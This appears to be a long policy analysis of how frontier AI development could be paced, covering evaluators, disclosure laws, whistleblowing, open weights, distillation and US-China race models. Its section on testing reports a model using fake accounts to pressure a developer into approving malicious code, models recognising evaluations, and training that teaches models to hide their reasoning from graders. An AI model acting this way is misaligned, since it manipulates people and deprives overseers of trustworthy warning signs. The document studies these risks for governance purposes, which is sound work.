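*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has close social ties to AI companies and depends on access that Anthropic can withdraw. METR discloses the social ties, and also that it shares a building with some employees of AI laboratories. It has published criticism of Anthropic, which suggests that the ties have not silenced it, but outsiders cannot tell whether they have softened its judgement. The objection about access is harder to answer, because Anthropic could end METR's access if it disliked the findings, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. Amodei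 wants legislation to require embedded evaluators, which could remove that power if the law also decided who appoints them.

Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) argues that talk of auditing is premature. An accountant checks a company's books against accepted standards, but there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra argues that researchers cannot develop such standards if they must rely on opaque judgements, so the underlying evidence should be public. Anthropic replies, in effect, that some of that evidence would speed up its rivals. Both concerns are reasonable. But results on how well safeguards work or how models misbehave should usually reveal less about building a better model than details of training methods do, so companies could publish many more of these results without giving away their training methods.

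### What the law makes companies disclose

Everything described so far is voluntary. Companies also have some legal duties to disclose, though these concern safety procedures and accidents more than speed.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model they release. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework, but it does not set a level of safety the framework must achieve.

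It is also unclear whether the attack on Hugging Face would count as a critical incident under SB 53. The law's definition depends mostly on death, injury or an actual catastrophe, and the attack hurt nobody. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers.

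The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, and report incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Much of this goes only to the regulator, and the public may see no more than summaries. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act's rules on these models.

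None of these laws requires a company to disclose how it divides its compute, and none limits how fast a company may advance. The lead sponsors of the laws in New York, Illinois and California think the laws are not enough. In September 2026 they asked frontier companies to agree immediately on a voluntary pacing framework that third parties could verify. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, they wrote that AI will probably advance faster than governments can currently act (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They did not intend the framework to replace legislation.

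### Staff who speak out

Employees often know about problems that a company has not disclosed. They can also tell an auditor which records to ask for. If a company discourages staff from talking, it therefore weakens other forms of oversight too.

In January 2026 OpenAI expanded its policy on how staff can raise concerns. AIWI judged the new policy the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). AIWI, which campaigns for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, had sent OpenAI's leadership a detailed critique of the previous version.

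Employees can find it hard to talk to outsiders even when their company has a good written policy. A company that handles dangerous technology needs some confidentiality rules. But someone who wants to tell Apollo about a problem at OpenAI may hesitate, knowing that Apollo must involve the company first unless OpenAI has already approved the contact.

Former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions of the assessment programme unacceptable, Mowshowitz reports.

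California's SB 53 protects employees who work on managing critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to address the problem. This protection doesn't cover reports to an outside evaluator such as METR. A law requiring embedded evaluators could close the gap by protecting staff who talk to them, as long as it also required the evaluators to keep legitimate secrets.

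### Models kept for internal use

Frontier companies use new models themselves before releasing them, and may never release some. On 15 July 2026, Anthropic's most capable model was known only as "Model 2", and outsiders could not use it. The company judged it slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, its strongest named model at the time.

Unreleased models matter most for pacing, because a company can use them to write code, run experiments and help build their successors. Apollo Research argues that some of the most severe risks of losing control may also arise before release, for example if a misaligned model interferes with the training of the next one.

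Many rules nevertheless apply only when a company releases a model. SB 53 requires a public report on each model at release. The EU's rules mainly cover models placed on the market, so they may not cover one used only for internal research. Such rules can encourage secrecy, because a company could avoid scrutiny by keeping its strongest model to itself and still get most of the model's value for research.

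SB 53 partly covers internal use. A large developer's framework must address the catastrophic risks of using its models internally, and the company must regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of those risks. The public does not see these summaries. At OpenAI, Transluce will examine at least one internal-only model but cannot publish its results. Anthropic has voluntarily gone further by assessing unreleased models along with released ones in its *Risk Report* (2026).

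A pacing law should therefore apply from the time a company starts training a model or using it internally, as Amodei proposes for risk assessments. This would add to the regulator's work, because companies produce many experimental versions that never become products. A threshold based on capability or compute could exclude most of them, but it would need regular updates so that small new models did not fall below it.

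### Reading and testing the models

Even an evaluator with full access to a company must still work out what its models can do and what they are trying to do. Many proposals for pacing depend on these assessments, because they let development continue until a test or warning sign indicates that it should slow down.

One possible warning sign is a chain of thought in which a model plans to work against its developers. Overseers can rely on this sign only as long as the written reasoning reflects the model's actual reasons. One of Apollo's tasks at OpenAI is to find out whether overseers would be able to detect reasoning about subverting safeguards.

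Training can make models harder to read. Apollo Research says its earlier joint work with OpenAI showed that, as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what a grader (whatever scores their attempts) prefers over what users ask for.

If training rewards a model partly for how its written reasoning looks to the grader, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well while hiding its actual reasons from overseers. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* says Anthropic's training exposed its models' reasoning to this pressure "quite a lot". A rule against such training would burden AI companies less than a pause would, but auditors would need access to training records to enforce it.

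Capability tests have a different weakness. Once a model passes nearly every task in one, the test can no longer show how much better the next model is. A security blogger's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), noted that this had happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research, and that the company had become less sure of its "low" rating for that risk. Evaluators can write harder tests, but these take time to build, and a rapid takeoff would shorten the time each one stays useful.

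Tests of behaviour are less reliable, because models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that during an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this came from improved training or from the models' awareness of being evaluated. The test scores look the same in both cases, but improved training would be real progress on safety and give Anthropic a better case for continuing, while awareness would mean that overseers have lost a warning sign and should be more cautious than before.

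Anthropic says its risk assessment is limited partly because such awareness may be more common than it believes, and its models might have stronger hidden capabilities. Evaluators can look for other evidence, such as behaviour in ordinary use or signals inside the model, but neither is yet a reliable measure of how far to trust a model.

The effect of worse tests on pacing depends on who bears the burden of proof. A rule that lets companies proceed until a test reveals danger becomes weaker as tests get worse, just as the models become more powerful. If companies must first show that a model is safe, as in Pachocki's proposal for common limits, worse tests slow them down, perhaps for much longer than the danger would justify. A cap on research compute can work without such tests, but regulators would still need some measure of danger to decide when to loosen it.

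## Open science and open weights

Open science and open weights make AI methods and models available to everyone, including a developer's rivals. Auditors and embedded evaluators, by contrast, must keep most of the company secrets they see confidential. Openness lets outsiders study AI without a company's permission, but it also leaves a developer that wants to slow down with more competitors close behind it.

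### How openness changes a race

Bostrom analysed this trade-off in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), when most leading developers still presented their latest work at conferences. He judged openness by its effect on two problems: getting advanced AI to do what its designers intend, and getting the people who control it to use it for the common good. He argued that openness can speed up development, make the race closer and let more people take part.

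Bostrom thought openness had a fairly weak effect on the speed of AI progress. Code and algorithms cost almost nothing to copy, so sharing them puts known techniques to use sooner. But companies that cannot profit from their ideas may spend less on finding new ones. His best guess was that a developer speeds up progress by choosing to share more, while a rule forcing everyone to share could speed it up or slow it down. Faster progress leaves less time to prepare, and safety research gains less from extra openness because researchers already publish much of it.

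He worried more about the effect on competition. If every developer has the same algorithms, only compute and data separate them, so more developers can get near the frontier. Suppose that designing and testing a control method takes six months after the rest of an AI system works. A developer with a year's lead can do this work and still finish first. One with a two-month lead must skip most of it or let someone else go first, and in a large enough field somebody will probably go ahead without safeguards. Similarly, only a developer far ahead could accept, at least for a while, a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

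The main benefit of openness is wider participation. Secrecy stops outsiders from making an AI safer or more capable. Bostrom suspected that safety suffers more, though this isn't obvious. Developers soon find out if their AI cannot do something, but they can easily deceive themselves about whether it is safe, so outside criticism is more useful for safety than for capability.

His verdict therefore depends on what a developer shares:

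| What the developer shares | Main benefit | Main danger | Bostrom's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Wider use; less chance that a small group monopolises AI | A closer race in the final stages | Good in the near term, probably harmful late |
| Data | Wider use | Developers become more alike | None given separately |
| Safety techniques and risk analysis | More people can work on control | Some capability methods may leak | Clearly good if little else leaks |
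| Capabilities and forecasts | Governments and the public can prepare | Rivals may race harder | Mixed |
| Goals, plans and governance | Trust between rivals; support for projects with widely shared aims | Little | Generally good |

Whether developers should publish their science and code depends on how soon dangerous AI will arrive. If it is far off, anything published today will have spread by then anyway, so a developer could publish openly at first and stop later. That was a reasonable plan in 2017. AI now does a good part of the research at the leading companies, so it is hard to argue that dangerous AI is still far off.

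Gan's model of three racing companies seems to support the opposite conclusion, since companies in the model have no reason to race if they publish all their capability research immediately. Bostrom likewise thought that developers who expect to share the benefits even if they lose have less reason to put speed before safety. But openness reduces the pressure to race only if nearly everyone shares nearly everything. Partial openness can bring followers close to the leader while leaving a large prize for whoever is first, and this is roughly the situation in 2026.

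### How far behind open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag behind the closed frontier as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a broad index of capabilities. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several of the biggest open releases since 2024 were two to six months behind when they were released.

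Open-weight models' lag behind the frontier does not seem to be shrinking. The research group Epoch AI put it at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, according to its *Open-weight models*. The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October that the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu, was six to seven months behind. The UK AI Security Institute estimated the lag at four to seven months in August, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

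Open models also look weaker on tests that their developers cannot see in advance. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that they lagged closed models by eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones. A likely reason is that some developers tune their models to the public tests.

These figures exclude models that companies keep for internal use, so the leaders' true lead is longer. Even so, Bostrom's six months of control work would be about twice as long as the current gap between the best public open-weight and closed models.

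The gap between open and closed models in coding matters more for pacing than the gap in most other skills, because AI models speed up research largely by writing software. According to the newsletter Interconnects, open models will probably stay close behind in coding, since public code is plentiful and developers can automatically check whether a program works.

### How followers keep up with a tenth of the compute

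Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two Chinese rivals, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers three ways such companies could stay close behind the leaders: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the outputs of the leaders' models.

Followers probably have no advantage in invention. Their shortage of compute gives them a reason to try risky ideas that might save a lot of it, but testing ideas also takes compute, and the richest companies can pay the most for researchers.

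Copying leaders' methods does more to help followers catch up. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, sometimes with several times less training compute. But leaders also copy followers, especially those that publish, and a follower that learns a new method may still need three months for a training run while the leader keeps improving its own models.

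Training on a stronger model's outputs, often called distillation, is the advantage that most favors followers over leaders. A follower collects many answers from the leader's model and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Epoch AI guesses, on patchy evidence, that distillation reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of ability severalfold. About 4 billion tokens (fragments of text) can be enough to transfer much of a model's reasoning ability, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude.

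A rough calculation suggests why a tenfold gap in compute produces a lag of only a few months. If chips and methods keep improving at the rates in the overhang example, effective compute grows about elevenfold a year. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute and the same methods would then be about 11 months behind. If distillation cuts the compute it needs by a factor of four, the lag falls to four and a half months, close to the lag Epoch AI measured in May.

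Distillation has limits. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained smaller models on the outputs of its R1 model. On a mathematics test, R1 scored 80 percent, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 73 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored only 29 percent. Developers trying to catch up also still need to do their own reinforcement learning to build strong reasoning models.

Distillation also makes followers dependent on the companies they follow. If the leaders paused, followers could catch up with the best models on sale, but would then have nothing better to copy. To overtake the leaders, they would have to make their own advances with much less compute. A company with a three-month lead could therefore pause for six months without necessarily ending up three months behind.

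Leaders could also slow followers by keeping their best models private or by policing access better. Anthropic told a Senate committee in June that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had run 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through about 25,000 fraudulent accounts in 44 days. Better policing would preserve more transparency, because keeping models private also hides them from most independent researchers.

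### Chinese open models in American companies

Businesses already use open models routinely. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, a company that runs open models for its customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. That is twice what OpenAI's service for software developers handled at the end of March, although OpenAI's volume has probably grown since.

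Many of the strongest open models are Chinese. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published a report on the use of Chinese models in the United States. They examined the rental platform Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. An Airbnb assistant based on Alibaba's Qwen models handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

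The chairmen found such use widespread but hard to track, because anyone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. They accepted that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best, and that the United States has no competitive open alternative at the same price. They also cited federal findings that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models.

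Their most relevant claim for pacing is that nobody can still assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. As evidence, they cite an American developer's report that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Five months is not much less than six, and Barry's estimate is slightly longer. But with a lag of that length, keeping a dangerous model off the market left about half a year before anyone could download something similar.

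Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models. This might reduce dependence on China, but it would do little to control the pace of the transition, because nobody can recall an American model's weights after release either.

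### Why published weights limit a later slowdown

A company that publishes a model's weights can no longer restrict the model, monitor its users or withdraw it, as it could if it only sold access. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that anyone can also remove the model's safeguards by fine-tuning, a short round of further training on chosen examples. The two chairmen put the cost of doing this to Zhipu's model at a few thousand dollars of compute.

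Releasing a model's weights rules out withdrawing it in an emergency if it proves dangerous, an option that would make a late pause much safer. Governments could make a company switch off a closed model, but they could not find and delete every copy of an open one.

Open weights could also undermine a waiting period. The AI Futures Project has suggested a nine-month wait before a company can use a new model for research. Open models three months behind the frontier would then be roughly six months ahead of the newest of its own models the company could use. Legislators would have to extend the wait to other developers' open models, and even then small companies and foreign rivals would probably still use them.

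Open models now pose a practical danger. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. According to public reports that the chairmen cite, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October with an open-source Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

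A slowdown can still be useful after weights are published. Regulators can no longer take away the capabilities already released, but they can limit the next model, because developing a stronger one still takes a great deal of compute. Limits on compute do less to stop people from running existing models, because developers keep fitting the same abilities into smaller ones. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

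A country also cannot solve the problem by persuading most developers to keep their weights private, because the lag depends on the most capable developer that still publishes. But so few developers publish near-frontier models that the lag could grow considerably if a handful of them stopped. Alibaba has recently kept more of its models closed, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

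### The open-weights letter and the replies

In July 2026, reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open models led the industry to defend openness. The debate had started with the appearance of Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model that came close to the American frontier, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The industry published its letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), with the date 24 July. It had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Nvidia, Meta, Amazon, Google and, somewhat later, OpenAI signed the letter, but Anthropic did not.

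The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own or paying frontier-model prices, and keep control of their data. They also argue that competition spreads the benefits and stops a few companies from controlling a critical technology. In their view, independent researchers can examine open models, find their flaws and develop safeguards, whereas closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They add that defenders against cyberattacks need models as strong as the attackers'.

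For anyone who wants a safe transition, the strongest argument for open weights is that they allow independent research. Researchers with the weights can study a model's internals, retrain it and publish the results without asking permission, a freedom that embedded evaluators don't have. A model three months behind the frontier is also good enough for much safety research. But weights alone don't show how a company trained a model, how it divides its compute or what its agents are doing, so open release cannot replace the oversight needed to control the pace of the transition.

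The law firm Mishcon de Reya takes the Hugging Face incident as evidence against relying on closed models. The incident does show that closed models can be dangerous when a well-resourced company runs them. It is weaker evidence about the value of openness, because nobody could have learned from published weights what OpenAI's agents were doing during that test.

Some supporters of openness also hope that many AI systems would keep one another in check. Bostrom doubted this because systems built from the same shared code might all have the same flaw. Openness also means that any agreement on pace would have to include more parties. But Bostrom accepted that openness makes a monopoly by a small group less likely, which is a serious benefit for people who fear a monopoly as much as an accident.

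Amodei replied for Anthropic on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", and agreed with the letter about competition and customers' control. He wrote that banning American businesses from using open models would not stop an authoritarian state from building powerful AI, and that criminals are unlikely to be among the legitimate businesses such a ban would restrict. He would instead restrict chip exports to China, act against large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

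Amodei disagreed with the signatories about defence. In biology, a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, while vaccines and other countermeasures take years to reach everyone. Giving defenders more access does not help much if attackers need so much less time. Neither Amodei nor the signatories have strong evidence about whether future models will help attackers or defenders more, but wrongly releasing such a model would be far harder to correct than wrongly withholding it.

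The signatories also defend distillation as a common and legitimate technique, and want the law to deal only with unlawful extraction. Amodei likewise favours targeted rules. Mishcon de Reya finds complaints about distillation odd from an industry that has been sued for training on allegedly pirated books. The firm also objects that worrying about powerful AI only when the wrong state has it "is not a safety argument". Both criticisms are reasonable, but neither changes how distillation affects a leader's ability to slow down.

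The companies in this dispute have commercial interests in its outcome. Nvidia gains when more companies run their own models, and Anthropic gains when companies pay for access to Claude. Google and OpenAI signed the letter but keep their strongest models closed. Within days of the letter, OpenAI also endorsed the employees' call for tools to pace AI development. The two positions are compatible only if those tools can include limits on what developers publish, which many other signatories would probably resist.

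### Between open and closed

Developers can publish some of their work and withhold the rest. Bostrom favoured letting outsiders contribute to safety work and supervise a project's plans without giving them all its technical details. Publishing safety methods but not capability methods follows from this position and is probably the easiest compromise to defend. It still withholds some useful safety research, because work that makes a model more reliable often makes it more capable too. Outsiders may also struggle to check a published safety method without access to a model strong enough to test it on.

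In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) favored mostly sharing papers and data but withholding the full code for running an advanced AI. She reasoned that rebuilding code from a paper is hard. AI agents that write and test code have weakened that reasoning, so this compromise now offers less protection.

Delayed release would let a developer watch how people use a closed model, and withdraw it if necessary, before publishing the weights. Meta has said it will "eventually" offer open versions of its next models, according to Epoch AI. During the delay, outside researchers and customers would have to work with older models. The delay also achieves little if a rival publishes an equally good model sooner. Chinese models now trail American ones so closely that an American company that waited six months would usually publish a model weaker than the best Chinese one already available.

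A company can instead give selected outsiders early access without releasing the weights. The Next Web reports that Anthropic does this in Project Glasswing, which lets vetted organisations use its cybersecurity models to find and fix flaws. This gives defenders a head start that open release would not. But the company decides who counts as a defender, so outsiders lose most of the independence that makes open weights valuable.

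Publishing weights only below a capability threshold would keep most of the economic benefits, since few businesses need the most dangerous abilities. Amodei's mandatory tests could identify which models fall below the threshold, and he notes that they would have to be global to be effective, which means China would have to take part. He welcomes industry proposals that would exempt start-ups and universities with weaker models. Under such a threshold, however, outside researchers would lose free access to the models most in need of study.

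A threshold also relies on tests that are becoming less reliable. Fine-tuning and better tools can make a model more capable after its release, so a model that passes today may later exceed the threshold. If evaluators discover that they misjudged a closed model, the company can withdraw it, but it can't recall weights it has published. Regulators should therefore ask for stronger evidence of safety before a company publishes weights than before it sells access.

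## How far one country can slow down alone

A government can regulate the companies on its own territory but not their rivals abroad, so the most common objection to pacing is that if the United States slows down, China wins. Leavy (2026) makes this objection in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, and Axios reports that American laboratories and policymakers also fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead.

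How much China would gain from an American slowdown depends on where its progress comes from. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the important question is how large the gap between American and Chinese models would be if the United States slowed down. They distinguish capabilities that China builds with its own chips, people and data from those it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models. If American companies slow down, what China can get from them also grows more slowly.

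### How long a follower takes to catch up

Gan turns this into a formula in the paper on agreements. A leader has capability F and a follower has capability F_B, on the same scale as in the takeoff model. The follower advances at the speed

dF_B/dt = own research + δ · (F − F_B)

The second term is diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods through publication, imitation, hiring or theft. Each month it closes a fraction δ of the gap between the two countries, so its effect shrinks as the follower catches up and stops if the follower takes the lead.

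Suppose the leader halts when the gap is G₀, and the follower's own research advances at a constant speed a. The gap G then shrinks by a + δG a month. Solving that equation gives

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) · exp(−δt) − a/δ

and the gap reaches zero after

T = (1/δ) · ln(1 + δG₀/a)

For example, suppose a follower is six months behind and has been keeping pace. If it gains one unit of capability a month, the gap is six units. If 80 percent of its progress comes from diffusion, it gains 0.8 units a month from the leader and 0.2 from its own research. Then δ is 0.8/6, or about 0.133, and T is 7.5 · ln(5), or about 12 months. The follower closes more than two thirds of the gap in the first six months, but needs another six for the rest because there is less and less left to copy. A follower that relied only on its own research would keep gaining one unit a month and catch up in six months.

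The more a follower depends on the leader, the longer the leader can stop before the follower catches up. But this does not prove that the United States could stop for a year, because Gan took both the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgement, then calculated how much diffusion would make them consistent. With a four-month lag, diffusion would have to account for 94 percent of the follower's progress, and with an eight-month lag, 58 percent. Gan's full model, in which compute grows and better models speed up research, gives 81 percent for a six-month lag. If the true share were 41 percent, the follower would catch up in 7.6 months.

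Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks slowing American AI is the most effective way to slow Chinese AI. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, he calls much of Chinese progress "parasitic" on American work, which reaches China through public ideas, leaked secrets, probable spying and distillation. The AI Futures Project also argues for starting with domestic rules because they would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. Slowing American AI would probably slow Chinese AI, but nobody has measured by how much.

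### When a slower leader loses its lead

A leader that slows down without halting can stay ahead indefinitely if it moves fast enough. If it advances at speed v, the gap changes by v − a − δG a month and settles towards

(v − a)/δ

The follower overtakes the leader only if v is less than a, the speed of the follower's research, and the leader doesn't finish takeoff first. In the example above, the leader therefore has to keep at least a fifth of its old speed.

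Slowing down still reduces how long the leader could later halt before the follower catches up. If the leader moves at half speed, the gap in the example shrinks from six units towards 2.25. If the leader then discovered a serious danger and had to halt, the follower would catch up in just under seven months instead of 12.

In Gan's full model, the follower's own research is 13 percent as fast as the leader's at the same date and capability. Because research speed depends on the square root of research compute, the leader could match the follower's speed with 0.86 percent of its total compute. A leader that put 0.5 percent of its compute into capability research and 25 percent into safety would lose its lead after about 20 months.

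This rules out the slowest pace in Gan's model of three competing companies, a research share of 0.06 percent. If a foreign rival were racing, the leader would lose its position in about 14 months at that share.

### Domestic rules that could raise the world's risk

Some rules that make the leading country's AI safer could make the world as a whole less safe. Without a foreign rival, a monthly risk ceiling reduces the chance of catastrophe in Gan's model from 75 to 65 percent. A waiting period, which Gan represents by making companies do research with a model from some months earlier, reduces it to 68 percent. Both raise the total risk when the follower keeps racing:

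| Leader's policy | Chance of catastrophe in either country | Part that comes from the follower |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80 percent | 13 points |
| Risk ceiling | 97 percent | 47 points |
| Waiting period | 87 percent | 36 points |
| 25 percent of compute to safety, taken from customers | 57 percent | 16 points |
| 5 percent of compute to capability research, 25 percent to safety | 41 percent | 31 points |
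| 12-month pause, with research compute moved into safety | 29 percent | 10 points |

The ceiling and the waiting period cause most of their delay late in takeoff, when AI is already very capable. This gives the follower time to nearly catch up, so both countries have highly dangerous AI at the same time. Gan also assumes that the follower accumulates safety knowledge only half as fast as the leader does at full speed. A low research share, by contrast, spreads the delay across the whole takeoff.

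The result depends on another strong assumption. In the main version, Gan assumes that the first country to finish takeoff ends the danger from both, for example by using its AI to stop the other from doing harm. Any rule that lengthens the dangerous final stretch then looks harmful. If each country instead remains dangerous until it finishes its own takeoff, the total risk is 99 percent at full speed or with the ceiling, and 97 percent with the waiting period. These two rules then no longer increase the risk, but the 12-month pause also becomes much less useful, leaving a risk of 94 percent.

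This is a reason to pair a waiting period with a cap that slows research from the start, as Lifland and Dean would ideally do anyway. It also strengthens the case for sharing safety methods with rivals. If the follower adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the 94 percent would fall to 47 percent.

### Nine times the compute

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Avi Parrack of the research organisation Forethought argues that the debate puts too much weight on how many months ahead American models are. In Parrack's view, the real American advantage is in AI compute, where the US has about nine times as much as China, a lead that would take China years to close. Parrack takes the safety case for pacing as given and asks only whether pacing would endanger national security.

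Compute can make up for lost time because it speeds up research. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. If the United States gave up some of its lead, it could still match China's research speed with part of its compute and use the rest for safety, security and serving customers.

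The United States could also run far more copies of its models. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, it could have about nine AI workers for every Chinese one and could assign several to defend against each attacker. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute left as China for everything else.

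Parrack adds that pacing may slow development only a little, because accidents also cause delays. OpenAI has lost weeks or months to forced pauses and a cancelled release. This is the weakest part of the argument, because it relies on one company's setbacks, which a slower pace might not have prevented.

Other estimates of the compute advantage vary, partly because they count different things. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the American share of compute capacity at 77 percent and China's at 12 percent, a ratio of 6.4. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a ratio of ten. *Securing the AI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, forecast that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. That is a ratio of about three,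 though the gap in computing power would be larger.

Spending plans suggest that the US advantage won't disappear soon. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned just over $53 billion across three years.

### Why the lead in models still matters

The US lead in models is much shorter. In the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, the China analyst Dan Wang puts it at six to nine months, although he also says the United States has seven times China's compute. Copying and distillation help explain why the lead is so short despite the gap in compute.

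Losing a short lead in model quality is less alarming if a country can still run many more AI workers than its rival. For ordinary economic output, the number of workers probably matters more than a few months' difference in quality. It might matter less in a cyberattack, where the first country to have a new capability could do serious damage before the other could respond. Parrack's argument is therefore stronger if AI advances gradually than if a single advance can decide the contest.

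Parrack's figures also make it harder to rely on Gan's 12 months. If a Chinese developer uses its chips as skilfully as an American rival with 3.5 times as many, Gan's square-root rule implies that its own research runs at just over half the American speed. It then needs diffusion for only about a quarter of its progress and would catch a halted leader in roughly seven months. If it used half its compute for capability research, the American company would have to use about 14 percent of its own to stay permanently ahead. The 15 percent cap that Larsen and Dean propose would only just allow that.

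Gan's figure of 12 months can still be right if Chinese developers' own research is much less productive than one would expect from their share of compute. In Gan's calibration, their research is only as fast as the leader's would be with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. That seems very low for companies that have published useful methods of their own, so a year is probably nearer the top of the plausible range than the middle.

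Parrack considers three objections. One is that China could pool its compute in a single project while American companies kept theirs separate. An American company with a quarter of the country's compute would then have 2.25 times as much as all of China and, by the same square-root rule, would do research about 1.5 times as fast. A company with a ninth of American compute would have no advantage.

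A more serious objection is that export controls could fail while the United States was holding back. The argument depends on China being unable to buy the chips it lacks, so a government planning to slow down for a year would need to know that the compute ratio would hold for at least that long.

The remaining objection is that the United States could misjudge its position and fall behind by accident. Gan's model suggests that it could recover. If the leader stood still for 36 months while the follower raced, the follower would overtake it, but the leader would still finish takeoff first, less than four months after restarting, because the follower would have nobody to copy once ahead and would have to rely on its own slow research. This result is reassuring only if the follower's research is in fact slow and the follower could not use its temporary lead to prevent a recovery.

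Not every safety rule would use up the national lead. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the measures safety advocates usually request would affect the race by perhaps 1 to 2 percent. The objection about China is much stronger against a long halt than against tests and audits.

### What would give the leader more time

The leader can gain time by slowing the follower's own research or by reducing diffusion. With a lag of six months and a catch-up time of 12, cutting either by a tenth adds about 0.6 months. Larger changes in Gan's full model have these effects:

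| Change | Time to catch a halted leader | Total risk if the leader uses all of that time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 29 percent |
| Follower's research capacity grows half as fast | 13.3 months | 24 percent |
| Follower's own research is 25 percent slower | 13.5 months | 24 percent |
| Diffusion is half as fast | 14.9 months | 18 percent |

Export controls on chips mainly affect the follower's own research. Better protection of model weights and limits on distillation reduce diffusion. In a 2026 essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argued that closing the loopholes in chip controls and stopping large-scale distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic would benefit commercially from both, but its argument agrees in direction with Gan's.

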